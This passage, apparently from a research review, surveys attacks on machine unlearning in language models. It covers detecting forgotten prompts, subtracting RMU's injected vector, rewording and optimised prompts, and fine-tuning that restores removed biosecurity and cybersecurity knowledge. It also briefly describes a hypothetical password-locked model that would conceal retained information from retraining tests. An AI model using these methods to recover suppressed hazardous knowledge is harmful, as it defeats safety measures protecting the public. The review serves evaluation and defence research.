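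Detection would help an attacker most when the attacker is choosing among many public models, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Its value depends on how common unlearned models are. If one model in 100 has undergone unlearning and a test correctly classifies 95% of both unlearned and other models, only about 16% of the models it flags will be unlearned. The attacker would still have far fewer models to examine, but would need further evidence about each one.

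### Identifying the forgotten prompts

An outsider who suspects unlearning can then try to tell whether a particular prompt concerns the forgotten material, which Chen and colleagues call *forget-data detection*. Their method measures four properties of the model's next-token probabilities: their entropy (a measure of uncertainty), the highest single probability, the share that goes to the few most likely tokens, and the divergence from the original model's distribution. These are the averages on WMDP questions for three of the models.

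| Model | Entropy: original / RMU / NPO | Highest probability: original / RMU / NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 1.96 / 3.88 / 0.001 | 0.62 / 0.54 / 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.43 / 7.29 / 0.000 | 0.28 / 0.15 / 1.00 |
| Yi-34B | 1.84 / 4.21 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.34 / 0.94 |

RMU made the models less certain about the next token, which fits Dang and colleagues' hypothesis better than the raw logits did. NPO made them almost completely certain. Models trained with either method can write gibberish, but a test based on certainty would have to check for both unusually low and unusually high values to detect both methods.

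With the NPO version of Zephyr-7B as a reference, the method classified more than 70% of prompts correctly and did best on NPO models. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but still leaves many errors. The method also needs token probabilities, which ordinary users may not be able to see, and the divergence measure needs a reference copy of the original model. The figures for that measure are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues report values well above zero for the original models, whose divergence from themselves should be zero.

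*FUMA*, a Stanford University study by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, gave an attacker the more exact task of picking out which of five questions a model had been made to forget. They produced 258 versions of Llama-2-7B, each made to forget a single question and answer about either one of TOFU's invented authors or a real public figure. The table shows how often different kinds of evidence ranked the right question first when the other four could come from any subject.

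| Evidence | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 reads the replies | 22.5% |
| Loss on each question | 19.8% |
| Change in loss from the original model | 49.3% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the added weights relative to the rest | 99.0% |

The replies were almost useless for detecting unlearning here because the researchers chose a setup in which they stayed plausible. Smaller models often collapsed or became incoherent in preliminary tests, so the study excluded them. If the model had answered one of the five questions with gibberish, GPT-4 could probably have picked it out easily. The result shows that unlearning can leave little visible trace in a reply, at least when the forget set is a single question.

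Loss alone failed because some questions are naturally harder to predict than others. Even after unlearning raises the loss on a forgotten question, it can still be lower than the loss on an unfamiliar one. Subtracting the original model's loss corrected for this and more than doubled accuracy.

The 99% figure depends on access to the weights and on how the developer stored the changes. Mou and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices. They measured how steeply the loss on each question changes with the weights, and compared the result for the added matrices with the result for the other weights. The forgotten question stood out because hundreds of updates had created a sharp local bump in the loss around it. The attack was still 98% accurate with 1,000 candidates. It also found the right question for 27 of 30 models when they replaced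 the shortlist with a collection of 2,878 questions sorted by subject.

If a developer merged the added matrices into the original weights before releasing the model, an outsider could no longer make the comparison directly. Gradients in the original weights alone identified the right question 32.7% of the time, which is above chance but far below 99%. The study didn't test models whose weights had all changed during unlearning.

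The attack's confidence rose with longer unlearning and with the number of forgotten questions about the same subject. Mou and colleagues see this as a trade-off between thorough and undetectable forgetting, and compare it to the Streisand effect. They limit the claim to methods like the one they used, and suggest that training on plausible alternatives might leave less of a trace.

### Refusals can reveal the subject too

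Training the model to decline politely does not necessarily avoid these problems. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, show that refusals can also reveal what the model was supposed to forget. Their example is a clinical assistant trained to suppress the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers other questions about the patient but refuses questions about HIV treatment, the refusal discloses the link.

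The study's attacker can question the model and read its replies, but can't see its probabilities, its weights or the model before unlearning. The attacker also has prompts from the retain set. The study assumes that these prompts also mention the forgotten person or organisation, in connection with facts the model may still disclose. The attack combines names and question patterns from these prompts into new questions, and concentrates on the combinations that draw unusual refusals.

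Au and colleagues tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on TOFU and two other question-and-answer datasets. Besides NPO and DPO, they used LUNAR, which steers activations towards those associated with "I don't know" replies. With one person or one related pair to forget, the attack identified the target in every run. It then recovered 86% to 95% of the forgotten prompts, averaged by unlearning method, depending on the dataset.

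| Method | Forgotten prompts recovered | Recovered prompts that were really forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 96.6% | 58.6% |
| NPO | 94.3% | 53.0% |
| LUNAR | 78.0% | 79.9% |

"Recovered" here means that a judge model considered the two prompts to be about the same topic, even if their wording differed. The attack also produced many false leads, especially for DPO and NPO, because models trained with these methods also refused neighbouring questions. These extra refusals could mislead even an exhaustive search. On the dataset about related pairs, asking every possible question identified the right pair in only 89% of runs, while the more selective attack always found it.

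The high recovery rate for NPO is somewhat surprising, since its loss doesn't reward refusals. The attack's scoring checks for refusals, so these NPO models must often have produced replies that resembled them. This scoring might miss a model whose replies were pure gibberish, though a person reading the replies would notice gibberish at least as easily as refusals.

Models that hid the answers still revealed the subject they had unlearned. On one dataset, the NPO models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, yet the attack recovered 96% of the prompts. Au and colleagues conclude that suppressing an answer and concealing what was suppressed are separate security properties, and that standard unlearning scores measure only suppression.

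The attack would be much harder if the forgotten person never appeared in the retained prompts, because the attacker would have to get the name from elsewhere. Larger forget sets may also make the attack less reliable. When models were made to forget two people, the attack always ranked the right two first, but it sometimes got the number of forgotten people wrong.

Au and colleagues say that rewording refusals is unlikely to be a sufficient defence, because the attack uses their meaning and combines evidence from many replies. Refusing more questions would make the target less obvious, but the model would be less useful and the boundary might still be visible. They suggest that developers aim for replies that don't let an observer tell forgotten subjects from ordinary ones, but leave how to do this to future work.

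## Does a gibberish reply show that the model still recognises the forgotten material?

Because a model that breaks down on only one subject must be detecting that subject, many people infer that the forgotten material is still inside it. The argument has four steps:

1. The unlearned model replies coherently to most prompts.
2. It breaks down only when a prompt concerns the forgotten topic.
3. The same weights process both kinds of prompt, so something the model computes must distinguish the topic.
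4. An association between the prompt and the forgotten material therefore survives in the weights.

The first two steps are observations, and a single gibberish reply can't establish them. *MLLMEraser* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, reports a model that, after GA, answered a retain-set question about where a person lives with one meaningless word repeated six times. Four other unlearning methods produced a fluent sentence naming the wrong city. Treating gibberish as a sign of a forgotten topic would have wrongly flagged a person the model was supposed to remember.

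If the first two steps hold, the third follows. But it establishes very little, because a retrained model could also distinguish a virology question from a cooking question.

The unlearning itself can also teach the model to recognise a topic. Suppose a developer took a model that had never trained on Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the invented author from TOFU, and ran RMU on questions about her without the answers. The model would probably learn to write gibberish whenever her name appeared. It would then recognise her name without ever having learned her father's profession.

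The fourth step fails because "association" can mean either a link from the name to a gibberish reply or a link from the name and the word "father" to "civil engineer". Only the second link would let somebody extract the forgotten fact. To find out whether it survives, researchers have to look inside the model or change what it computes.

### Removing the vector that RMU injects

In 2024, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai tried to remove whatever RMU was adding to Zephyr-7B. They spent a few days on that one model and described the work in an informal research note, where they also reported finding junk in the RMU version from the start of layer 8.

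They ran the original and RMU models on a set of hazardous prompts and averaged each model's activations at the last token. The difference between the averages estimates the direction of the injected vector. Scaled to length 1, it is

$$\hat r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{RMU}} - \bar h_{\text{original}}}{\left\|\bar h_{\text{RMU}} - \bar h_{\text{original}}\right\|}$$

While the RMU model processed a new prompt, they subtracted the part of every activation that lay along this direction:

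$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

If an activation consists of a useful part of length 1 and a perpendicular junk part of length 6, subtracting the junk part leaves the useful part unchanged. Arditi and Chughtai estimated one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, and removed both at once. They did not retrain the model or show it any answers.

The model's replies to hazardous prompts became mostly coherent again, and its activations moved back towards the original model's. This is good evidence that the injected vector caused the gibberish. It doesn't show that the model had kept the facts, because a model could regain its fluency without them. Some of the restored replies were wrong. For one question, the original model gave a specific answer, while the repaired model replied fluently that none was known.

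Arditi and Chughtai therefore measured how much of the accuracy lost to RMU came back on WMDP:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy after removal} - \text{accuracy of RMU model}}{\text{accuracy of original model} - \text{accuracy of RMU model}}$$

Recovery was about 71% in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. The subtraction uses the same two directions for every question, so it is very unlikely to have supplied the answers to hundreds of them. Much of the biology knowledge must still have been in the weights. The wrong replies are consistent with this, because even the original model gets more than a third of the biology questions wrong.

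### What the unrecovered part may mean

Arditi and Chughtai interpreted the remaining 29% and 55% as a deeper kind of unlearning, in which the model can't access its knowledge even when the junk is removed. They suggested that the neurons now adding junk used to help produce the answers, and that removing the junk doesn't restore that help.

That explanation has little left to account for after a more thorough repair. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the same RMU model but estimated a separate direction for each layer. They report the following biology scores.

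| Model | WMDP biology accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 64.4% |
| RMU | 29.9% |
| RMU, Arditi and Chughtai's removal | 54.2% |
| RMU, a direction removed at each layer | 64.7% |
| The same, estimated without the original model, using Wikipedia text | 52.5% |
| The same, estimated without the original model, using MMLU questions | 54.6% |

Removing a separate direction at each layer restored the full biology score. The 0.3-point gain over the original is about four of 1,273 questions, too few to be meaningful. In cybersecurity, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 41.6%, recovering about 93% of what was lost from the original 42.6%. Most of what looked like deep unlearning was probably due to an incomplete repair. Removing directions only at layers 5, 6 and 7, the ones RMU had edited, was enough to restore the biology score.

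Arditi and Chughtai's method is of little practical use to an attacker because it needs the original model, which the attacker could simply question instead. Łucki and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the RMU model's activations on hazardous prompts with its own activations on harmless text (last two rows of the table). They still recovered roughly two thirds or more of the lost biology score, although this cruder estimate lowered MMLU accuracy from 57.1% to between 52% and 54%.

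They also tried the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output matrix to the activations at earlier layers to read an answer from them. At the best layer, it found the right biology answer 66.2% of the time on the original model but only 31.8% on the RMU model, even though the same RMU weights produced the right answers once the injected vector was removed. A drop like this would normally suggest that the knowledge had gone. Here, the injected vector seems to stop the model from working out the answer at all, so the logit lens can't find it in the activations even though the weights still store the necessary knowledge.

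Whether the RMU model replies in gibberish is a poor guide to what knowledge it retains, because fluency and knowledge can return separately. Łucki and colleagues could easily get the model to converse about WMDP questions by placing specially optimised text before them, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The text that recovered the most correct multiple-choice answers did not necessarily make the model coherent.

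Knowledge can also survive in models that don't write gibberish. Łucki and colleagues used DPO to train another copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse hazardous questions. Removing a direction at each layer raised its biology accuracy from 27.9% to 50.7%, recovering about 62% of the accuracy it had lost. Like a model that writes gibberish on one topic, a model that refuses on one topic has to recognise that topic.

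### The reply from the WMDP team, and a later replication

A WMDP co-author welcomed Arditi and Chughtai's result and explained that the paper had mainly considered an attacker who can fine-tune a model through a company's online service but never holds the weights. The company can then apply unlearning after the fine-tuning. The team had therefore tested only GCG and probing, which trains a small classifier to read answers from the activations. The team later pointed out that the paper did acknowledge the danger from attackers with full access and included an experiment on it.

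The reply is fair as a defence of RMU's intended use, because a customer of an online service can't subtract vectors from the activations. But the knowledge is in the weights regardless of who has access to them, and a developer who publishes the weights has to expect someone to try the subtraction.

A personal note on the blog duahaulaplanh, based on an undergraduate thesis, reports similar figures for Gemma-2-2B. Removing a single direction, the average of the biology and cybersecurity directions, recovered 74.2% of the lost biology score and 65.8% of the lost cybersecurity score. The second figure is a share of a small loss, because the original model scored only 34.9% in cybersecurity and RMU lowered that to 26.8%. Removing a random direction, a control missing from Arditi and Chughtai's work, recovered nothing.

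The biology and cybersecurity directions in Gemma were also very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers. Removing the cybersecurity direction alone recovered 68.5% of the biology loss. If that result holds up, the injected vector is closer to a general signal for "forgotten topic" than to a record of the topic's content. The work tested only one small model, which the author lists as a limitation, and nobody has formally reviewed it.

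*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) built a similar mechanism by hand. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many features. Its encoder measures how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder holds the vector each feature contributes. The researchers picked features related to the unwanted knowledge and injected a large vector whenever those features fired. To test whether the encoder was only classifying the topic, so that any large vector would do the damage, they kept the encoder and injected random vectors instead. Unlearning became much weaker and did more harm to the model's other abilities, which suggests that the choice of vector mattered in this system as well as recognising the topic.

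### Testing for the facts themselves

Removing a direction works when unlearning has added one large vector. *Activation patching* is more general. It copies activations from one model or prompt to another and measures the effect on the answer. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied patching to unlearned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo-7B, and also restored some of their original weights. It concluded that unlearning changes how a model retrieves its knowledge rather than erasing it.

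Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests for leftover knowledge add substantial new information to the model. Patching may do this too if the activations that the original model computed for the same question already contain the answer. A correct reply after patching then wouldn't show that the unlearned model had kept the answer.

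Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, patch in the other direction and use a retrained model as a control. They take a forget-set answer, feed the question and answer to the original model, and record the log-probability of the tokens that carry the fact, such as "civil engineer". They then replace the activations at one layer with the retrained model's and measure how far the log-probability falls. Call this drop Δ₁. They repeat the step with the unlearned model's activations to get Δ₂. The *Unlearning Depth Score* for one example combines the layers l at which Δ₁ exceeds 0.05:

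$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_{1,l}\cdot \text{clip}\left(\Delta_{2,l}/\Delta_{1,l},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_{1,l}}$$

A score of 1 means the unlearned model's activations are as unhelpful to the original model as the retrained model's, and a score of 0 means they work as well as the original's own. Lee and colleagues checked the score on TOFU models that had never trained on half of the forget set, and got between 0.46 and 0.50. On a pool of 60 models, half trained with the forget set and half without, the score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.971, while ROUGE, which compares the wording of replies, had an AUC of 0.722.

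This comes much closer to testing for the fact than reading the replies does, but *TULIP* (2026) points out that when the receiving model already knows the answer, its later layers may complete the fact on their own. An activation that carried only "this is Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an author I have seen before" might be enough for the original model to supply "civil engineer", so a low score could mean only that the unlearned model still recognises the author. The score could also be wrong in the opposite direction, because a large junk vector could push it towards 1 while the weights still stored the answer.

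*TULIP* avoids the first problem by patching activations into a model that never learned the fact. If that model then produces the answer, the activation must have contained it. In the experiments, such a model could read out the answer as well as the trained one if the activation came from after a certain layer. *TULIP* therefore separates *forming* an answer, which requires the knowledge, from *reading it out*, which a model can do without having learned the fact. The layer where forming ends and reading out begins varied widely between inputs.

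### Which words in the prompt still matter

Researchers who can't see the activations can still change the prompt and watch the output. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, developed a method called UNPACT that deletes one token of the prompt at a time. The contribution of token $x_i$ to an answer y is

$$C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) - LP(x \setminus x_i,\, y)$$

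LP is the answer's average log-probability per token, given either the full prompt $x$ or the prompt with $x_i$ removed. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the *key tokens*. This method measures how much each token influences the answer, and it requires the answer's probabilities but not the model's attention weights.

The experiments covered six unlearning methods: GA and NPO, each with an ordinary or a KL retain loss; RMU; and *task vectors*, which overtrain a copy of the model on the forget set and subtract the resulting change in weights. The models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. The forgotten material came from BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books and WMDP's biosecurity section.

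For each question, they compared the key tokens before and after unlearning, and counted the model as keeping its focus if the two sets had a cosine similarity above 0.5. They then tried to recover lost answers by adding a short instruction to the prompt, such as "Focus on … to answer", filled in with different subsets of the original key tokens. For comparison, they sampled many replies to the unchanged question. The results are averages over the six methods.

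| Material | Focus kept, answer retained | Focus kept, answer lost | Recovered by sampling | Recovered by emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 69.6% | 35.4% | 33.8% | 51.2% |
| Harry Potter | 49.6% | 28.2% | 15.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP | 24.3% | 18.0% | 31.3% | 54.4% |

Zhang, Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning works mainly by disrupting the model's focus on the words that lead to the right answer, and that much of the knowledge remains. The recovery figures for news and Harry Potter support the second claim fairly well, because those questions are open-ended and a reminder to focus on "Northern" would give little help to a model that had lost the answer.

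The evidence about focus is weaker. When the model gives a new answer, UNPACT finds the key tokens for that answer, which would naturally depend on different words. The loss of focus may therefore be partly a result of the wrong answer rather than its cause. The researchers also tuned their cutoffs for key tokens on the difference between correct and incorrect replies, which could exaggerate that difference. On WMDP, even the retained answers kept their focus in only about a quarter of cases.

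Guessing could also account for much of the 54.4% WMDP recovery figure if one success among several attempted emphases counts as a recovery. Three independent guesses at a four-choice question include the right answer 58% of the time. Testing a retrained model on the same series of prompts would show how much of the figure is luck, but the study has no such control.

Most of the lost answers printed in the study are fluent but wrong, so they are more relevant to surviving associations than to gibberish. After unlearning, one model changed a 6.5% pay rise to 7%. Another answered a question about a deadline with a depth and a width in kilometres. For RMU, which tends to produce gibberish, emphasis recovered only 9.5% of the lost news answers and 14.3% of those about Harry Potter. Stressing the topic's vocabulary may also help trigger the injected vector.

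### When the model ignores the whole prompt

Zhang, Qian and colleagues also looked at total collapse, which they produced by training for longer than the methods' developers recommend. In the case they illustrate, no prompt token had any real influence on the output, and the model wrote the same sort of nonsense whatever the question. They attribute the collapse to the loss penalising common words such as "when" and "get".

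Gibberish from a collapsed model is not evidence of recognition. The four-step argument applies only if the model's output depends on the topic, and a collapsed model's output doesn't depend on anything in the prompt.

The study measured, for each method at five stages of training, the share of lost answers that emphasis recovered and the share of replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. With a KL retain loss, NPO was easy to reverse at first but became destructive with further training. RMU was less prone to collapse, but further training did little to reduce the share of answers that emphasis could recover. As nonsense increased in the NPO runs, emphasis recovered a smaller share of the lost answers. The facts may have been disappearing, or the model may have been losing the ability to express any answer. Rewording the prompt can't distinguish these possibilities once the model's output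 no longer depends on the prompt.

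## How much forgotten information has been recovered by prompting and retraining?

Further training can help show whether a model has lost a fact or only the ability to express it, because training can restore the model's ability to write. But not every attacker can train the model. Customers of a chat service can only change their prompts, unless the company also lets them fine-tune a model on their own examples. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model or use gradients to search for a prompt that recovers the fact.

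### Rewording the question

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested what prompts alone can recover. They used RMU and LLMU, the gradient ascent method, to remove WMDP's hazardous material from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The unlearned models gave nonsensical replies to hazardous questions. Doshi and Stickland then altered WMDP's multiple-choice questions by adding filler text or five solved questions on another subject, rewriting the question as a poem, replacing its technical terms, or translating it.

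They report that such changes raised accuracy by up to 1750%, from 1.0% to 17.8%, on questions that the original model answered correctly 46.6% of the time. The table gives absolute accuracies in per cent, with the most effective change for each model.

| Model, method, subject | Original | Unlearned | Best rewording | Questions answered, before and after | Correct among those answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
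| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | 46.6 | 1.0 | 17.8 (Farsi) | 2, 38 | 46.8 |
| Llama, LLMU, biology | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 (Hindi) | 5, 77 | 48.6 |
| Llama, RMU, cybersecurity | 46.6 | 6.0 | 16.4 (technical terms removed) | 18, 60 | 27.4 |
| Llama, RMU, biology | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 (solved maths questions first) | 36, 70 | 30.4 |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 (Hindi) | 37, 91 | 32.1 |
| Zephyr, LLMU, cybersecurity | 42.0 | 14.3 | 14.3 (no gain) | 22, 22 | 64.2 |

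An unanswered question counts as wrong, so a model can score far below the 25% expected from guessing. Dividing the overall accuracy by the accuracy among answered questions gives the share of questions the model answered. In the 1750% case, that share rose from about 2% to 38%, while accuracy among answered questions fell from 51.4% to 46.8%. The translation therefore helped mainly by getting the model to answer. But 46.8% is still far above guessing, so the model had kept some of the knowledge.

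Rewording recovered less information from RMU than from LLMU on Llama, but more on Zephyr. The RMU models answered many more questions after rewording, but only 27% to 37% of those answers were correct. Translation may explain some of the weak results, since the original models would probably also have scored lower in Hindi or Farsi than in English.

Doshi and Stickland's choice of models made large relative gains more likely. When tuning the unlearning, they looked for versions that scored below 20%. A model that guessed on every question would score about 25%, so they were selecting models that often gave no valid answer. The exception is Zephyr with RMU on WMDP, for which they used the model Li and colleagues released.

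### Automated attacks on TOFU

A more persistent attacker can revise a prompt after each failure. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) automated this with a second language model in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* They made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget two TOFU authors with one of four methods: NPO, its simpler variant SimNPO, RMU, or Mekala and colleagues' method, AltPO. The second model wrote prompts in eight styles, including role play, hypothetical questions and unfinished sentences. A judge model scored how much of the true answer each reply revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

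The attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% on the model before unlearning. Several of the unlearned models had a forget quality above 0.91, which means they were very similar to a retrained model by TOFU's own test. But with only 40 questions, an unlearned model can score just above 0.91 even if there is a gap of 0.125 between its truth-ratio curve and the retrained model's.

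The success rates probably include some lucky guesses. A retrained model can repeat an author's name and guess a plausible profession, and the judge might score that above 0.2. The judge's scores also had a 0.924 correlation with ROUGE, which rewards familiar phrasing as well as correct facts. When Gupta and colleagues checked ten replies by hand, they agreed with the judge on seven. Running the same attacks on a retrained model would show the success rate to expect without any knowledge of the authors.

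When Gupta and colleagues simply translated the forget-set questions into seven other languages, only 2.95% of the replies leaked the answer. Doshi and Stickland, by contrast, found translation to be one of the most effective changes to the prompt. One possible reason is that a model learns about TOFU's fictional authors from a small set of English examples, whereas it learns biology from a huge and varied training corpus. Doshi and Stickland's test was also easier, because the model chose among four options instead of writing the answer.

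These results provide little evidence about gibberish. When Mekala and colleagues tested unlearning on two authors, NPO produced mostly clean text, and they designed AltPO to avoid nonsense. The attacks succeeded at broadly similar rates against all four methods, so fluent replies did not prevent extraction.

### Optimised prompts and unrelated training data

An attacker with the weights can use gradients to find effective prompt text. Li and colleagues tried this with the GCG attack and failed. Łucki and colleagues changed the attack by placing the optimised text before the question, aiming to stop the model from recognising the hazardous topic. They optimised the text on six WMDP questions, then tested the same text on the whole biology set.

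They also fine-tuned the unlearned models on a few examples from the retain set, which covers neighbouring subjects but excludes the hazardous material. They included the model they had trained with DPO for comparison. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
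| Fine-tuned on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

After fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Ten texts on neighbouring subjects could not have taught it that many answers. The fine-tuning recovered about 92% of the accuracy lost to RMU, 80% of that lost to DPO and 66% of that lost to NPO. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models regained all of their lost accuracy.

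The RMU model, which had written gibberish on hazardous questions, and the DPO model, which had learned to refuse them, both regained most of their accuracy. Łucki and colleagues see NPO's greater resistance as a sign of deeper unlearning, though their NPO model also lost more general ability, scoring 52.1% on MMLU against the RMU model's 57.1%. They counted the most probable of the four options as the model's answer, so a model could score well without writing a readable reply.

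Fine-tuning can recover forgotten information even when the training data is general web text. When Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Llama's biology accuracy rose to 72.0% after RMU and 72.7% after LLMU, slightly above the original 71.0%. In most cases, 100 training steps restored all the lost accuracy. The best prompt had raised the same RMU model's accuracy to only 21.3%. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the weights, but those prompts could not extract it.

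### Training on loosely related text

Retraining on unrelated text mostly restores a model's general behaviour. An attacker can also retrain the model on text close to the forgotten subject that does not contain the answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of *relearning* on hazardous knowledge, copyrighted text and individual names.

For WMDP, they chose 15 questions and had GPT write paragraphs of general background based on public articles. They checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on them. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10.

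For the copyrighted text, the researchers trained a Llama 2 model to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then made it forget the excerpt. They fine-tuned it again on general facts about three characters and asked it to complete 15 passages from the excerpt. The last two columns give the ROUGE overlap between its completions and the real text.

| Method | WMDP rating, unlearned | WMDP rating, relearned | Novel overlap, unlearned | Novel overlap, relearned |
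|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 5.92 | n/a | 0.84 | n/a |
| GA | 1.27 | 6.20 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| GA, ordinary retain loss | 1.29 | 6.13 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| GA, KL retain loss | 2.19 | 6.14 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 | 5.87 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

SCRUB trains a model to diverge from its original version on the forget set. Zephyr-7B, the model used for the WMDP ratings, did produce gibberish after unlearning. In one example, it replied with a string of dots and verbs with stray endings, followed by a readable fragment about a virus protein. After being retrained on two public articles about influenza, it wrote a detailed reply that included information not found in the articles.

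The novel is better evidence that the model had kept specific information, because even a fluent model could not reproduce a long passage word for word unless it had stored the wording. The general facts about the characters included none of the excerpt. GPT-4's rating is weaker evidence because it measures how relevant and useful a reply is, so it would rise if the model simply became fluent again, even if some of its facts were wrong. The original model also partly declined the hazardous request in the printed example, which may help explain why some relearned models scored higher than it did.

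Retraining also recovered forgotten names when the unlearned model's earlier replies had been readable but wrong. When asked to continue a list of one TOFU author's books, the unlearned model replied "Tensor Law". After training on questions that never mentioned the missing title, it correctly gave *Le Petit Sultan*. Hu and colleagues recovered the target words more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but the rate fell as unlearning ran longer.

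Hu and colleagues attribute relearning to associations between different parts of a text. In a small experiment, they trained Llama 2 to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, and made it forget them. They then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" became more likely again even though it never appeared in the new training data. After 17 steps of this fine-tuning, the model produced the pair in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once.

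Recovery also depended heavily on how the new training text related to the forgotten text. Training on lists that ended in "Anthony" recovered the pair every time, compared with 20% of the time for lists of women's names and 9% for Japanese or gibberish text.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

When a model is retrained on text close to the forgotten subject, it can be hard to tell whether it has recovered the old information or learned it again from the text. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test to distinguish the two, which Roger describes in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024). They make a model forget a set of independent facts, fine-tune it on some of them, and then test it on the others.

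Suppose a developer tries to remove 200 facts from a model, and an evaluator then retrains it on 100 of them. The model learns those 100 answers and learns to answer questions in that format, but none of this reveals the other 100 facts. If it then answers many questions about those other facts correctly, it must already have had the information. A model without the information would also answer every question after retraining, but it would do no better than guessing.

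This makes the test well suited to models that write gibberish, because retraining removes the gibberish without supplying the missing answers. But the retrained model's score should be compared with the score expected from guessing, not with the unlearned model's score, because a model that used to answer nothing can rise from 0% to 25% on four-choice questions just by starting to guess.

The facts have to be independent for this to work. Deeb and Roger therefore used four datasets:

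- the years of major historical events
- MMLU questions, with different subjects for retraining and testing
- WMDP questions, without those that tested skills or repeated the same fact
- random birth years for invented people, which they first taught to the model

The birth years give the cleanest test, since one person's randomly chosen year of birth says nothing about another's.

After retraining, none of the three unlearning methods tested (RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers) came close to halving the model's accuracy on the held-out facts, even when the unlearning was strong enough to begin destroying the model. Accuracy doesn't show whether the unlearned models wrote gibberish, but these results show that many facts can still be recovered from a heavily damaged model.

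A commenter on Roger's article objected that the test might be too strict. Even if someone perfectly removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, the model's other knowledge might leave a "hole" that a few new facts would fill. Roger replied that an attacker could exploit such a hole too. The objection is also much weaker for random birth years, because the model's other knowledge gives no clue to the missing ones.

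A low score after retraining is less conclusive than a high one. Roger describes a hypothetical model that resists fine-tuning but reveals the hazardous information when given a password. This model would pass the retraining test with the information still in its weights. He reports that the existing methods for resisting fine-tuning all failed when attackers changed the training settings.

### Shared wording as an explanation

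The related-topic explanation does not fit all of this evidence. Deeb and Roger, for example, restored forgotten business knowledge by training on other subjects such as chemistry. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that shared wording matters more than a shared topic.

Yoon and colleagues first re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose results had shown more recovery after retraining on more relevant text. The more relevant datasets were also larger, so models had trained on them for longer. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of steps for every dataset and took the best result for each, most of the difference disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, retraining on meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler recovered about as much as retraining on passages about Harry Potter. But they measured recovery by ROUGE overlap with the original model's answers,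 so some of the gain may have come from restored phrasing.

Their main experiment avoided that problem by looking for complete names. They made a Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors and then asked for the authors' full names, given details such as a place and date of birth. They compared two kinds of training data. One asked other questions about the forgotten authors, and often included their names. The other asked for the full names of different authors in nearly the same words as the test questions. To measure how alike two sentences were, they used

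$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Here d is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, and |s| is the length of a sentence. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the data about different authors and 0.23 for the data about the forgotten authors.

After unlearning with GA, NPO and SCRUB, training on similarly worded questions about different authors consistently recovered more names than training on other questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of GA, the questions about the forgotten authors recovered nothing, but a few updates on the questions about different authors brought names back. Yoon and colleagues found that training a retrained model on either dataset recovered no names at any point they checked. The data therefore hadn't taught the answers, and the names must have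 come from information left after unlearning.

They traced the effect to how unlearning treats different parts of an answer. In "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", the opening words form a template that appears in many answers, while the name is the information to forget. They compared the average prediction loss on the two parts:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{name}}}$$

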